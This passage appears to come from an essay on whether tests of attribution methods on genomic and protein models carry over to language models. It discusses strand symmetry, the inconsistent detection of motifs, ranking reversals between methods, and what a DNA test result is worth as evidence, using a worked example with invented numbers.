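Biological models have an advantage over purpose-built networks because people train them in the ordinary way and for practical use. Biologists also have decades of independent measurements to compare them with, although these describe proteins and cells rather than the mechanism inside the model. *InterPLM* also used features to suggest annotations missing from the database. This is sensible, but it weakens the test, because a feature that matches no annotation can then count as either an error or a discovery, and only an experiment on the protein could show which it is.

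#### Evaluation specific to each field

Zhou and colleagues argue that general benchmarks miss features specific to genomics, including rules for combining motifs, dependencies between distant positions, biased base composition and the symmetry of the two DNA strands. Because the strands are complementary, a motif can appear on either one, and on the opposite strand it reads backwards with each letter replaced by its complement. A method could do well on photographs without being tested on any of these features.

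Success on DNA doesn't show that a method can handle negation, sarcasm or pronouns that refer to someone three paragraphs earlier, because DNA has none of these. But Zhou and colleagues are contrasting DNA with images and tables. Text, like DNA, has long-range dependencies and rules of combination, so DNA is more like text than photographs are.

A whole field may also be too broad a category for validating an attribution method. Within genomics, the same method on the same kind of network found the CTCF motif but missed the TBP motif. If results vary this much between two transcription factors, a benchmark for genomics or language will not predict how well a method works on a particular task.

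#### The same procedure, a new ranking

A third position is that the testing approach carries over to other networks but the ranking of attribution methods does not. The evidence that rankings don't carry over is strong, since GradCAM did much worse on realistic DNA than on simple DNA, and plain and integrated gradients swapped ranks between BERT and an LSTM.

A DNA result is still some evidence about whether a method works on language models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 per cent of methods work on language models, and that 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest would pass a DNA test. A pass then raises the chance that a method works on language models from 30 to 39 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 10 per cent. Failure is the more informative result whenever the test is easy to pass. This advantage shrinks if the DNA test is hard for reasons that don't apply to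 text, such as when the network never used the motif.

Much of the procedure has obvious equivalents in text, such as counterfactual edits in place of mutations. Some of the rules that Zhou and colleagues propose for laboratory work would be even easier to follow with a language model. They want researchers to choose which predictions to test before running any experiment, to sample from the whole range of attribution scores instead of only the highest, and to report every failure. For a language model, this would mean also intervening on words and components that the explanation marks as unimportant, and a computer can run thousands of these experiments where a biologist may be able to run only a few.
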